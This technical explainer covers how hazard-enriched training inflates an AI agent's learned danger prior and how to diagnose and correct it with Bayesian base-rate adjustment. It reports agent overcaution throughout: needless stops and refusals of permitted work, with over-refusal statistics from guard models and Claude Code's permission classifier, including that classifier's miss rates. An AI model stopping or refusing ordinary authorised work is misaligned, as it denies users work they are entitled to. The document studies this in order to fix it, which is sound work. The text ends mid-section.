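# Correcting learned danger priors after training on hazard-enriched data

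## How hazard-rich training inflates an agent's estimate of danger

An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and making payments. Nearly all of these actions are harmless. A few are hazards, meaning situations or actions that would cause serious harm if the agent went ahead. Developers want the agent to stop, refuse or ask when it meets a hazard, so they usually train it on far more hazards than it will meet in use. This makes the agent better at recognising danger, but it also makes the agent behave as if danger were common and stop when given ordinary work.

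The base rate of hazards is the share of cases in a stated population that are hazards. A model's danger prior is the base rate its behavior implies, and problems arise when the two differ. In an invented example with round numbers, developers enrich a coding agent's training data by adding hazards until 20% of consequential actions are hazards. Consequential actions are those that can change something other people depend on, such as deleting a branch or migrating a database. In use, only 0.1% of these actions, or 1 in 1,000, are hazards. A needless stop counts as a loss of 1 and a missed hazard as a loss of 100.

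Needless stops add up, even if each one seems minor, and they wear out the people who have to answer them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of the permission system in the company's coding agent, reports that users accept 93% of the prompts that ask for their approval and over time stop looking closely at what they approve. An agent that asks too often can therefore end up less safe.

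### Why developers add hazards

The example agent would learn very little from natural-frequency data, in which hazards are as common as they are in use. The developers would need a million consequential actions to show it 1,000 hazards, and a model that labelled every action safe would be right 99.9% of the time.

Real examples of hazards are also slow to collect, for training as well as for testing. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which agents deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, or attempted migrations on a production database. But its staff could assemble only 52 actions for a test set of real overreach, compared with 10,000 ordinary actions, because each case "requires Claude attempting something dangerous in a real session".

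So developers create hazards for training. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model, a separate model that checks an agent's actions before they run. Its data generator writes a scenario with one dangerous action, then two variants with the same beginning in which the agent declines the action or finds a safer route, then a harmless task that uses the same tools, so one run in four contains a hazard. The training set behind another guard model, *DT-Guard* (2026), is 39% unsafe, 55% safe and 6% borderline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the highest proportion of the three, with the developer Reflection using five harmful tasks for every harmless one in safety training.

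### How the frequency gets into the model

Classifiers commonly learn by minimising log-loss, or cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model puts less probability on the right answer. *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) lists log-loss as a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. During training, the true probability is the one that holds in the training data.

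Suppose that a recursive delete in a directory the agent did not create occurs in 5 of every 1,000 hazards and 1 of every 1,000 safe actions. A million training actions contain 200,000 hazards and 800,000 safe actions, so they include 1,000 hazardous deletes and 800 safe ones. If the model's inputs don't distinguish these deletes further, the probability of hazard that minimises log-loss is 1,000 out of 1,800, or 56%. At the same rates, a million deployment actions with only 1,000 hazards include 5 hazardous deletes and 999 safe ones, so the correct probability there is 0.5%.

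Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a probability on evidence, puts this compactly when written in odds (the probability of a hazard divided by the probability of no hazard):

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds of a hazard come from the base rate, before anyone looks at the particular action. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the case is a hazard than if it is safe; for the delete it is 5. The prior odds are 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4, in training and 1 to 999 in deployment, so for the same evidence the trained model's odds are about 250 times too high.

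| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Hazard probability if the base rate is 20% | Hazard probability if the base rate is 0.1% | Cheaper act in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4% | 0.01% | go ahead |
| 1 | 20% | 0.1% | go ahead |
| 5 | 56% | 0.5% | go ahead |
| 20 | 83% | 2.0% | stop |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 50% | stop |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 99% | stop |

With the example's costs, stopping is the better choice once the probability of a hazard passes about 1%. Every figure in the 20% column is above that, even in the top row, where the evidence is ten times more likely under a safe action than under a hazard, so an agent with this danger prior stops in every case in the table. The prior matters only when the evidence leaves doubt, so the two columns are nearly equal in the last row.

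### What a cautious act mixes together

Whether an agent stops depends on the base rate of danger it assumes, how it interprets the evidence, and its threshold, the danger score above which it stops, refuses or asks. Someone who sees an agent stop before overwriting a shared branch can't tell which of these was responsible. The agent may treat disasters as common, it may have misread the command, or its owner may have wanted it to stop at the slightest risk. Heiser and colleagues have the classifier supply probabilities and a separate decision rule supply the costs, but most agents don't separate the two.

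The permission system in Anthropic's account shows how misleading a raw stop rate can be. A fast first pass, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking, stops 8.5% of ordinary actions; that is its false-alarm rate, the share of safe cases that it stops. A slower second pass then reasons about whatever the first one flagged. Together they stop only 0.4%, but the miss rate, the share of hazards let through, rises from 6.6% to 17% on the 52 real cases. Someone who saw only the 8.5% might diagnose an inflated danger prior, when much of it was a deliberate choice of threshold. (How much is hard to say, because the second pass also gets more out of the evidence by reasoning about it.)

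The right fix depends on this distinction. If the prior is at fault but a developer trains the agent to treat recursive deletes as unremarkable, the agent will no longer stop needlessly, but it will also lose its ability to tell a bad delete from a good one.

### Label shift, and hazards that look different

If enrichment changes only how common hazards are, it causes label shift, in which the frequency of each class changes but the cases within each class look the same as before. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) discuss label shift in medicine in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*. It can arise when a disease becomes rarer or more common, but they think it arises even more often because researchers deliberately over-represent a rare class. Applying Bayes' rule to the model's output corrects for the shift without a new model.

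Label shift also undoes calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. On held-out enriched data, the example model may be perfectly calibrated, so that 56% of the actions it scores at 56% are hazards. In deployment, about 0.5% of the actions with that score are hazards, and a calibration check on the enriched data would not detect the error.

Training hazards may also look different from real ones, which is a separate problem from a wrong base rate. If the training hazards are staged wipes of whole disks, while the real ones start with a user who vaguely asks to have old branches deleted, then the likelihood ratios are wrong and no single change to the base rate will correct them.

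Real enriched data sets probably involve some of both. *DT-Guard* also rebalanced nine types of risk, so some types make up a larger share of the hazards than they did in the source data. Reflection dropped tasks that its model already handled reliably, so the remaining tasks, both harmful and harmless, are disproportionately hard. Zheng and colleagues generate safe cases that share their openings with unsafe ones, unlike most safe work in the world. These choices are sensible for teaching a model to tell safe cases from unsafe ones, but they make pure label shift an approximation, which a developer should test before relying on it.

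### Signs of the effect in trained models

The experimental evidence is weaker than the algebra because few experiments change only the training mix. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) come close in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*. They trained a small Brazilian-Portuguese chat model six times with the same 1,539 examples of refusal and 280 of helping, and varied only the amount of general data. When general data rose from 10% to 50% of the mix, refusal examples fell from roughly 76% to 42% of it, and the model wrongly refused 2 of 34 legitimate requests instead of 11. At 60% general data, it wrongly refused 4. The whole curve is exploratory, and with one training run per point and 34 test items, that last rise may be noise. Still, the drop from 11 to 2 is in the direction we would expect if the model absorbed the base rate in its training data.

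Zheng and colleagues saw a similar shift in their guard model. After its first training stage, it stopped 30.7% of safe cases and missed 8.9% of unsafe ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of supplying them, changed these rates to 24.7% and 11.7%. When they instead raised safe cases to 70% of the data, false alarms fell to 15.5% and misses rose to 23.8%. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 81.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 81.4% with the new mix. This is roughly what we would expect if the new mix had shifted the model's starting assumption about danger but taught it little about telling safe cases from unsafe ones.

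The Beam result is harder to interpret. During reinforcement learning, refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% and compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%, both in relative terms. A later stage, in which the released model learned to imitate two specialised teachers, reversed part of the first change and most of the second. The safety tasks made up only 5% of the training mixture, and Reflection did not vary the five-to-one ratio on its own, so the ratio is only a possible cause.

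Training on hazards also doesn't always push a model towards caution. Zheng and colleagues tested other guard models for agents, and one stopped 73.5% of safe cases and missed 1.2% of unsafe ones, while another stopped 5.6% of safe cases and missed 25.3% of unsafe ones. Enrichment makes an inflated danger prior likely, but researchers have to measure a given agent to find out whether it has one.

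### Where the danger prior sits

How to correct the prior depends on where it is, and there are three main possibilities.

The easiest danger estimate to reach is that of a separate classifier, a model that returns a score or a verdict for each proposed action. StepGuard works this way, and so does the permission system in Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced as the default for most individual and team plans. If the classifier produces a usable score, a developer can adjust the score or the threshold without changing the agent. The relevant base rate is the share of hazardous actions among those that reach the classifier. In Claude Code, file reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier, so hazards should be more common among the remaining actions than among all the agent's actions.

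Often there is no separate classifier, and the language model that does the task also judges whether it is dangerous. The model gives no visible danger score, so its prior shows only in what it writes and does. *AgentBoundary* (2026) lists typical symptoms: the agent stops before a write that the user has authorised, mistakes local or synthetic test data for harmful data, or gives generic safety advice instead of doing the task. Such a model can at least read a statement about how common hazards are.

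The prior is hardest to isolate in a policy and value function trained end to end. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from its observations so far, and a value function is its learned estimate of the total future reward an action will bring. When the example agent has no informative evidence about whether a hazard is present, going ahead costs 0.2 × 100 = 20 on average in training, and stopping costs 0.8. In deployment, going ahead costs 0.1 and stopping costs almost 1. The learned value therefore overstates the cost of going ahead by a factor of 200. The prior is hard to separate out because this value is a single number that already combines the frequency of hazards with the harm they do. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pessimism in a self-driving car that has practised too much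 on icy roads.

Language-model agents may fit both of these last two cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a coding model trained alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded for not reverting them. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) mentions earlier work that used reinforcement learning to train agents to execute benign requests, refuse malicious ones and ask before sensitive actions. Such a model can discuss danger in words, but its habit of stopping may come from rewards that no prompt fully overrides. It makes sense to treat it as both cases until tests show otherwise.

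### Realistic caution

Any correction should aim for realistic caution, meaning the right action given the real base rate and costs, which is not the same as less caution. In the table, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 means only a 2% chance of a hazard in deployment. The agent should still stop, even though 98 of every 100 such stops will be needless. An agent tuned until most of its stops were justified would fail to stop for hazards worth stopping for.

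The severity of each kind of error can affect the decision to stop an action as much as the base rate does. In Claude Code, a false alarm usually causes only one retry, because the agent receives the refusal and looks for another way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Anthropic has the system call in a human, or end the process if nobody is available, so the next false alarm is more disruptive. If the loss from a missed hazard in the example were 10,000 instead of 100, the true base rate of 1 in 1,000 would justify stopping an action even with no evidence against it.

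## Finding out whether the learned base rate is the fault

An agent that stops too often may have an inflated danger prior. It may also be poor at telling hazards from safe actions, be deliberately cautious, or react to alarming words like "kill" or "wipe" regardless of what the action does. Diagnosis has to come before correction because a new base rate fixes only the first problem and would harm an agent whose caution is deliberate.

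### Criterion and sensitivity

Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar, describes a detector with two quantities. Sensitivity is how well the detector's evidence separates hazards from safe cases. The criterion is the amount of evidence at which it stops. (Medical writers use "sensitivity" for the share of real cases that a test catches. A clearer name for that share is the detection rate, which equals 1 minus the miss rate.)

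In the standard version, the strength of the evidence follows one bell curve among safe cases and another among hazards, equally wide but further along. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z of a share is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of cases below it. Lowering the criterion catches more hazards and stops more safe cases, but does not change d′.

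The guard model that Zheng and colleagues trained behaved almost like this. Training on more safe cases gave it fewer false alarms and more misses, but d′ only moved from 1.87 to 1.73, so nearly all of the change was in the criterion. Claude Code's permission system is different. Its fast first pass has a d′ of about 2.9 and the two passes together about 3.6, so the slower pass improves sensitivity as well as raising the criterion. (These are rough figures, since the miss rates come from only 52 real cases and real evidence needn't follow bell curves.)

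A low criterion can itself have two causes. An agent that minimises its expected loss stops when the likelihood ratio of the evidence exceeds

odds against a hazard × (cost of a needless stop ÷ cost of a miss)

With the example agent's costs and the true base rate of 0.1%, the criterion is 999 × 1/100, or about 10. With the training base rate of 20%, it is 4 × 1/100, or 0.04. A second agent that assumes the correct 0.1%, but whose owner puts the cost of a miss at 25,000, also has a criterion of about 0.04. The two agents stop in the same cases, so nobody can tell them apart by counting stops.

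To distinguish an inflated prior from requested caution, a developer needs the agent's probability of danger as well as its decision. If the model gives a score, the developer can compare it with the outcomes. If it doesn't, the developer can look for the source of the caution, such as an instruction to err on the side of blocking, then remove it and see how far the stop rate falls. The size of the fall shows how much of the caution was requested, though the prior may be inflated as well.

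Reactions to wording are easier to test. A tester describes the same harmless action twice, once as "killing a stalled process" and once as "ending a stalled process", and does the same for some real hazards. An inflated prior raises the danger score of both versions equally, so if only the "killing" version scores high, the agent is responding to that word.

### Reading a calibration plot

A calibration plot groups actions by their danger score and shows what share of each group turned out to be hazards. If the scores are right, the points lie on the diagonal. The plot needs data in which hazards occur at their natural frequency, because a model can't in general be calibrated on two samples with different base rates (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023, *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*).

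The plot is easiest to read with both axes in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), because a wrong base rate then moves every point by the same amount. In the example, the training odds are 250 times the deployment odds, so every point lies 5.5 (the natural logarithm of 250) below the diagonal.

| Cause of the stops | Points on the log-odds plot | Check that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated danger prior | A line below the diagonal and parallel to it | The gap is the same for every kind of action |
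| Poor sensitivity | On the diagonal but bunched near the base rate, or on a flatter line if the model is overconfident | d′ is low |
| Intended caution | On the diagonal, with a stopping threshold at a very low score | Stops fall when the developer changes the instruction or the stated costs |
| Reaction to wording | Below the diagonal for alarming descriptions only | Rewording the action changes its score |

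An agent with poor sensitivity stops needlessly when the developers have set its threshold low enough to still catch most hazards. An agent can also have several of these problems at once. For example, a line that is both too low and too flat suggests an inflated prior in an overconfident model.

The plot requires a lot of labeling, because 10,000 actions sampled at their natural frequency contain only about 10 hazards and leave the high-score groups nearly empty. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, suggest choosing the cases to label by their scores, either in equal numbers from each score range or with more from the ranges where labels help most. This doesn't distort the plot, which only compares cases within a range. Reweighting the enriched test set to resemble deployment would take even less labeling, but it assumes label shift, which the plot is partly meant to test.

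### The base rate the model learned

If the plot does suggest that the prior is at fault, correcting it requires both the base rate the model learned and the real one. The share of hazards in the training mix is only an estimate of the learned rate. The two would match if the model had learned the training probabilities exactly, but networks overfit, training stops short of the optimum, and later stages of training alter what earlier ones taught.

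*Prior2Posterior* (Bhat, More and colleagues, 2024) calculates the learned prior from the model instead, by averaging the probabilities the trained model gives each class over its training data. If the example agent's danger scores averaged 17% over its training actions, its learned base rate would be 17%, even though 20% of the labels were hazards.

Bhat and colleagues trained image classifiers on classes of very uneven size and tested them on classes of equal size. In one version of the CIFAR100 image set, the most common class had 200 times as many training images as the rarest. Accuracy on this version was 43.39% with no correction, 48.68% after a correction based on label counts, and 49.61% after one based on the learned prior. The label-count correction therefore achieved most of the gain. When the ratio was 10 to 1, the two corrections differed by only 0.1 points. Bhat and colleagues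 also tuned a scaling factor on held-out data, which may explain part of the learned prior's advantage.

The learned prior mattered more in models whose later training had already compensated for the uneven classes. For these, Bhat and colleagues based the average partly on held-out data with the same balance as the test set. Correcting by label counts removed the same bias twice and lowered accuracy on the ImageNet-LT image set. Correcting by the learned prior raised accuracy there from 53.82% to 54.67%, and on a version of CIFAR10 from 80.75% to 85.77%. An agent trained in several stages, each with its own mix of hazards, is in a similar position because there is no single share of hazards to count.

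*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) had earlier compared the same two ways of estimating the learned prior, averaging predictions and counting labels. They gave almost identical accuracy on two image sets. On a third, Places365, averaging gave 32.99% and counting gave 28.03%, and the results from counting varied widely between runs. Label counts are therefore often good enough, but averaging takes only one pass over the training data and guards against cases where counts work poorly.

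In the CIFAR100 experiment, the model favored the common classes even more than the label counts implied. If agents do the same, the example agent's danger prior would be somewhat below 20%, since hazards are still the minority in its training data. But these results all come from image classifiers, so a developer would have to measure the gap between an agent's learned prior and the hazard rate in its training data.

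### The base rate in deployment, without labels

An agent in use produces plenty of actions but no labels. Suppose a classifier detects 83% of hazards and falsely flags 0.4% of safe actions, the rates Anthropic measured for Claude Code's full permission system. If it checks 100,000 actions, of which 100 are hazards, it stops 83 hazards and about 400 safe actions. Counting alarms would then put the base rate at 0.483%, nearly five times the true rate of 0.1%. González and colleagues describe this error as the estimate inheriting the classifier's bias. Averaging the classifier's danger scores gives an even worse estimate. If the classifier was calibrated at a base rate of 20%, its scores should be about 98% for flagged actions and 4% for the rest, which average to 4.5%.

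Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, improve on that average with expectation-maximization, a general method for estimating a quantity when some of the data, here the labels, are missing. It works as follows:

1. Take the learned base rate, 20%, as the first guess.
2. Convert each action's score to odds, multiply by the ratio of the guessed odds to the learned odds, and convert back to a probability.
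3. Average these revised probabilities over all the actions. The average is the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops moving.

Each round makes the deployment data more probable under the model, until that probability reaches a maximum. In the example, the guesses run 4.5%, 1.2%, 0.56%, 0.36% and 0.27%, and settle at 0.1%. Saerens and colleagues never needed more than five rounds in their first experiment, but the base rates there were between 10% and 90%. Here the estimate is nearly three times the true rate after five rounds, and it takes 18 to come within 10% of the true rate.

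Their networks, trained on classes of equal size, also show how large the remaining error can be. When the true share of a class was 10%, expectation-maximization gave an average estimate of 14.7%, and the older method, inverting the confusion matrix, gave 18.1%. Both estimates were off in the direction of the 50% training share. Classification accuracy was only slightly lower, at 93.6% and 93.1%, compared with 94.0% when the true share was used. But an estimate that is off by a few percentage points would be useless for hazards with a true share of 0.1%.

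Expectation-maximization also relies on well-calibrated scores. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, a 2020 paper, reports that this kind of estimate does worse than matrix inversion when applied naively. Recalibrating the scores first can help, but in one of Sipka and colleagues' ImageNet tests, it cut the accuracy after expectation-maximization from 34.63% to 27.26%.

Matrix inversion needs only the classifier's verdicts. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call their version black-box shift estimation. A fixed classifier's verdict depends only on what it sees, so if hazards and safe cases each look the same as before, its detection and false-alarm rates are the same as before too. The developer can measure both on held-out enriched data and use them in deployment:

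alarm share = detection rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)

Solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (alarm share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the two-class formula gives (0.483 − 0.4) ÷ (83 − 0.4), or 0.1%. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator. With more classes, the same calculation involves inverting a matrix of how often the classifier gives each verdict for each true class. Lipton and colleagues assume that label shift holds, that the training data include every class that occurs in deployment, and that the verdicts carry some information about the class. They allow the classifier's scores to be biased or uncalibrated.

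### Why rare hazards defeat these estimates

*Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2017) shows that both methods recover the exact base rate under label shift when applied to the whole population. It gives no such guarantee for finite samples, where estimates can be far from the true rate if hazards are rare.

Suppose the developer has the false-alarm rate slightly wrong. The classifier still raises alarms on 0.483% of actions, but if the developer assumes a false-alarm rate of 0.3% instead of 0.4%, the formula gives a base rate of 0.22%, more than twice the true rate. If the developer assumes 0.5%, it gives −0.02%. Errors of this size are common. A measured rate of 0.4% on 10,000 actions is based on only about 40 stops, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.29% to 0.54%. Unless someone checks those stops by hand, the count may also include real hazards,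 about 8 of them if the base rate is 0.1%.

The trouble with inversion here is in the numerator, which is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. The usual warning concerns the denominator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when the detection rate is barely higher than the false-alarm rate, but the denominator here is 82.6%, large enough to avoid this.

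Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, met the same problem at Pinterest, where they estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks the rules. At a true rate of 0.1%, a labeller that detects 90% of violations and has a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% nearly doubles the measured figure. They give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate, with b for the base rate:

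[Var(alarm share) + b² × Var(detection rate) + (1 − b)² × Var(false-alarm rate)] ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)²

When b is 0.001, b² is one in a million, so uncertainty about the detection rate barely affects the estimate, while uncertainty about the false-alarm rate counts nearly in full. gu-log (2026), a blog summarising Anthropic's tests, reports that the full system missed 5.7% of a second set of hazards, 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out, compared with 17% of the first set. In the example, using that better detection rate changes the estimate only from 0.10% to 0.09%. The developer would need about 64,000 verified safe actions to measure the false-alarm rate precisely enough for an estimate of 0.1% give or take 0.06 percentage points.

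Constraints and priors can rule out impossible estimates, but they can't supply the missing information. Sipka and colleagues avoid negative estimates by searching only among possible base rates for the one that best explains the verdicts. In one CIFAR100 test, plain inversion cut accuracy from 31.66% to 21.37%, while the constrained search raised it to 33.00%. But for the agent with an assumed false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the search would return a base rate of zero, and an agent using that rate would never stop.

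A Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over the possible shares of each class, can steady the estimate further. Setting its parameter to 3 for each class, as Sipka and colleagues did, has the effect of adding two imaginary hazards and two imaginary safe actions to the data. In 1,000 real actions with one hazard, that would triple the estimate from 0.1% to 0.3%, even if every label were known. This setting helped when the true classes were equally common, raising accuracy in an ImageNet test from 35.91% to 36.57%, but when they were uneven, it cut accuracy on Places365 from 82.04% to 73.27%.

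When hazards are rare, the prior should strongly favour safe actions. Parameters of 2 for hazards and 1,000 for safe actions add one imaginary hazard and 999 imaginary safe actions, which pulls the estimated hazard rate towards 0.1% and keeps it above zero. A developer could choose these parameters from incident logs. But if the alarms carry little information, the estimate will mostly reflect the developer's own guess.

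### When people have to label cases

Estimates from unlabelled data work well enough when hazards are common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-on packages for agents, used a classifier with an 82.5% detection rate and a 5.8% false-alarm rate. It flagged 26.1% of packages, and the correction raised that estimate only to 26.5%. The false-alarm rate is over ten times the one in the example, but it is small compared with the share of packages that have flaws.

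Dobi and colleagues apply the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the agent example, the false-alarm rate is 83% of the measured rate. The correction is then necessary but unreliable, so someone has to label deployment cases.

Reviewing the alarms is the best first step. In the example, 100,000 actions produce 483 alarms, and a reviewer who checks them all finds 83 hazards. This gives a minimum base rate of 0.083% without any assumption about false alarms. Dividing it by the detection rate accounts for missed hazards. The detection rate was estimated from only 52 real hazards, so it could plausibly be from 70% to 91%. That puts the base rate between 0.09% and 0.12%, before allowing for chance variation in the 83. This is a far better estimate than inversion gave, and it requires a few hundred labels.

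It still relies on the hazards in deployment resembling those in the test. If the classifier can't detect some kind of hazard, checking its alarms won't reveal those hazards. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a language model judging the work of transaction agents raised no alarms on one set of data. There was nothing to scale up, and a rate of zero from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate. More sophisticated estimators can't be relied on either when hazards have changed in appearance as well as frequency. González and colleagues tested six under several kinds of shift and found that none handled all of them.

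So reviewers also need to label some actions that raised no alarm. Dobi and colleagues draw a random sample that favors content with high risk scores, then weight each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. The scores guide the sampling but never count as labels, and every item has some chance of selection. In production, this found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. In their simulation, moderately favoring high-scoring items narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but favoring them very strongly made it 2.9 times as wide as the moderate setting did, because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

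A language model can do some of this labelling, but its false alarms bring back the original problem. At Pinterest, when the measured rate jumps, experts check the positives that influence the estimate most before accepting the change as real. Hazards may make up only 1 in 1,000 of an agent's actions, so a person should probably check every positive.

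## Adjusting danger scores to the real base rate

If a model's scores are wrong only because it learned the wrong base rate, a developer can correct each score with a short calculation, without changing the model. The example agent learned a base rate of 20%, but the real rate is 0.1%.

### The correction for two classes

In training and in deployment alike, the odds of a hazard are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Label shift leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged, so dividing the deployment equation by the training one cancels it:

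corrected odds = raw odds × (real prior odds ÷ learned prior odds)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the equivalent result for probabilities. If p is the raw score, b the learned base rate and b′ the real one, the corrected score is

p′ = b′(p − pb) ÷ (b − pb + b′p − bb′)

The proof works because only the likelihood ratio matters. Solving for the probability of the evidence under each class separately would involve more unknowns than equations.

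Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

corrected log-odds = raw log-odds + ln(real prior odds) − ln(learned prior odds)

In the example, the constant is ln(1/999) − ln(1/4) = −6.91 + 1.39 = −5.52. This is also the gap between the points and the diagonal on the log-odds calibration plot.

| Raw score | Raw log-odds | Corrected log-odds | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −5.5 | 0.4% |
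| 90% | 2.2 | −3.3 | 3.5% |
| 99% | 4.6 | −0.9 | 28% |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 1.4 | 80% |

Weiss and Provost (2003), in *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, reach the same answer by counting. They calculate how much the training data inflate the ratio of rare to common cases, here about 250 times, and count each common case that many times. The example's training data held 1,000 hazardous recursive deletes and 800 safe ones, so the corrected probability for a delete is 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 250 × 800), or 0.5%. They warn against dividing the rare cases' shares of the data instead of the ratios, which here would give 20% ÷ 0.1% = 200 and make all the corrected odds a quarter too high. When they trained decision trees on balanced classes from 26 data sets, the correction cut the error rate by a relative 10.6% overall and raised it on only one data set.

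### What the correction does to high scores

Adding the same constant to every score's log-odds doesn't change their order, so for a single stop-or-go decision, a developer could get the same result by moving the cut-off instead. But corrected scores can also be used by people who read them and by software that adds up risk over several actions. A developer who corrects the scores also has to change the old cut-off, because a cut-off of 50% applied to corrected scores would let through every action with a raw score below 99.6%.

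After the correction, accuracy matters most for scores near 100%. The difference between 99% and 99.9% mattered little before, since both meant "almost certainly a hazard", but the correction turns those scores into 28% and 80%. An error of the same size in the middle of the scale, say 50.9% instead of 50%, only moves the corrected score from 0.40% to 0.41%.

*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) gives the general rule. If the true probability is P and the score is too high by ε, the relative error in the likelihood ratio is ε ÷ [P(1 − P − ε)], which grows quickly as P approaches 0 or 1. Alsulaimawi considers this reassuring because the estimates are most reliable near 50%, where classification is hardest. This helps only if the hard cases in deployment also have raw scores near 50%. When hazards are rare, the cases that are equally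 likely to be dangerous or safe have raw scores of about 99.6%, where the estimates are poor.

Rounding alone can cause large errors in the corrected score when the original score is near 1. A score recorded as 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, so the corrected score could be anything from 21% to 44%. A developer who plans to correct scores should record the log-odds, or at least keep many more decimal places.

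### More than two classes

Many guard models sort actions into several kinds of hazard. For any number of classes, the correction multiplies the model's probability for each class by that class's real share divided by its learned share, then divides all the results by their sum so that they add up to 1. Saerens and colleagues gave this formula in 2002 and described it as already well known.

Suppose the training data were 80% safe actions, 15% destructive commands and 5% data leaks, while the real shares are 99.9%, 0.09% and 0.01%. The multipliers are then 1.25, 0.006 and 0.002. If the model gives an action a 50% probability of being safe, 30% of being destructive and 20% of being a leak, the corrected probabilities are 99.6%, 0.29% and 0.06%.

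With several classes, the correction can change how actions rank by total danger. An action rated 60% leak and 40% safe initially ranks above one rated 50% destructive and 50% safe. After the correction, the first has a 0.24% chance of being a hazard and the second has a 0.48% chance, because leaks were more overrepresented in the training data than destructive commands. This change is desirable if the real-world shares used in the correction are accurate. A developer who rebalanced the types of hazard therefore can't correct the total danger score with a single constant.

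In a neural network, the correction adds ln(real share ÷ learned share) to each class's logit, the raw number the network computes before converting its outputs to probabilities. Deep-learning researchers call this logit adjustment and know it mostly through *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020). The paper describes the method as a classic idea it is revisiting, and applies it either to a trained network's outputs or inside the training loss.

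Their usual recipe would make an overcautious agent even more cautious. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) describes the developer as only subtracting the logarithm of each class's training share. That suits image benchmarks, which weight every class equally, however rare. For the example agent, it would replace a base rate of 20% with one of 50%, and a raw score of 50% would become 80%. The developer must also add the logarithm of each class's real share, an extension that *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) credits to Hong and colleagues.

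### When the formula is valid

Elkan points out that the theorem concerns true probabilities, regardless of how they are estimated. A model's scores are only estimates, so the developer needs to calibrate them on the training distribution before correcting them. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts* makes the same point about logit adjustment. Ideally, the network would reproduce the training probabilities exactly. No real network does, but the method requires it to be at least calibrated.

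Suppose the example agent is overconfident, so that its log-odds are twice what they should be. An action whose raw score should be 90% gets 98.8%, and the formula turns this into 24% instead of 3.5%. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number fitted on held-out data, would fix this fault if the developer did it before applying the formula. Doing it afterwards would also halve the formula's constant.

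Recalibrating can also change the base rate that the scores imply. Sipka and colleagues tried a version of temperature scaling that adds a constant for each class. On a version of the CIFAR100 image set with uneven class sizes, it raised accuracy after prior correction from 34.06% to 34.54% when they estimated the learned prior from the model's average predictions. When they estimated the prior from label counts instead, recalibrating lowered accuracy from 33.99% to 30.41%. It seems safest to recalibrate first and then estimate the learned prior from the recalibrated scores.

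The formula also assumes label shift. Saerens and colleagues call this a natural requirement, but it holds only if whoever assembled the training data chose examples solely by class. Even then, a model that saw few examples of a class may not have learned how much that class varies. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) raises this objection to logit adjustment, arguing that rare classes still vary widely at test time and a few training examples can't cover that variation.

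The developer has to know both base rates, and an error in the real one is likely to matter more. If the learned base rate is really 17% instead of 20%, a raw score of 99% should become 33% instead of 28%. If the real base rate is 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the same score should become 44%. With rare hazards, a developer can easily get the real base rate wrong by a factor of two. The learned prior is still worth measuring. When Bhat and colleagues added their correction to published methods for uneven classes, accuracy rose by between 0.22 and 1.67 percentage points in all twelve comparisons they list for two large image sets.

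### Reweighting compared with retraining

Experiments on small classifiers suggest that adjusting a model's outputs arithmetically can be a reasonable substitute for training it on the right mix of classes. Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on artificial numerical data with two equally common classes. When one class made up only 10% of the test cases, the network's accuracy was 90.1%, and the formula raised it to 94.0%.

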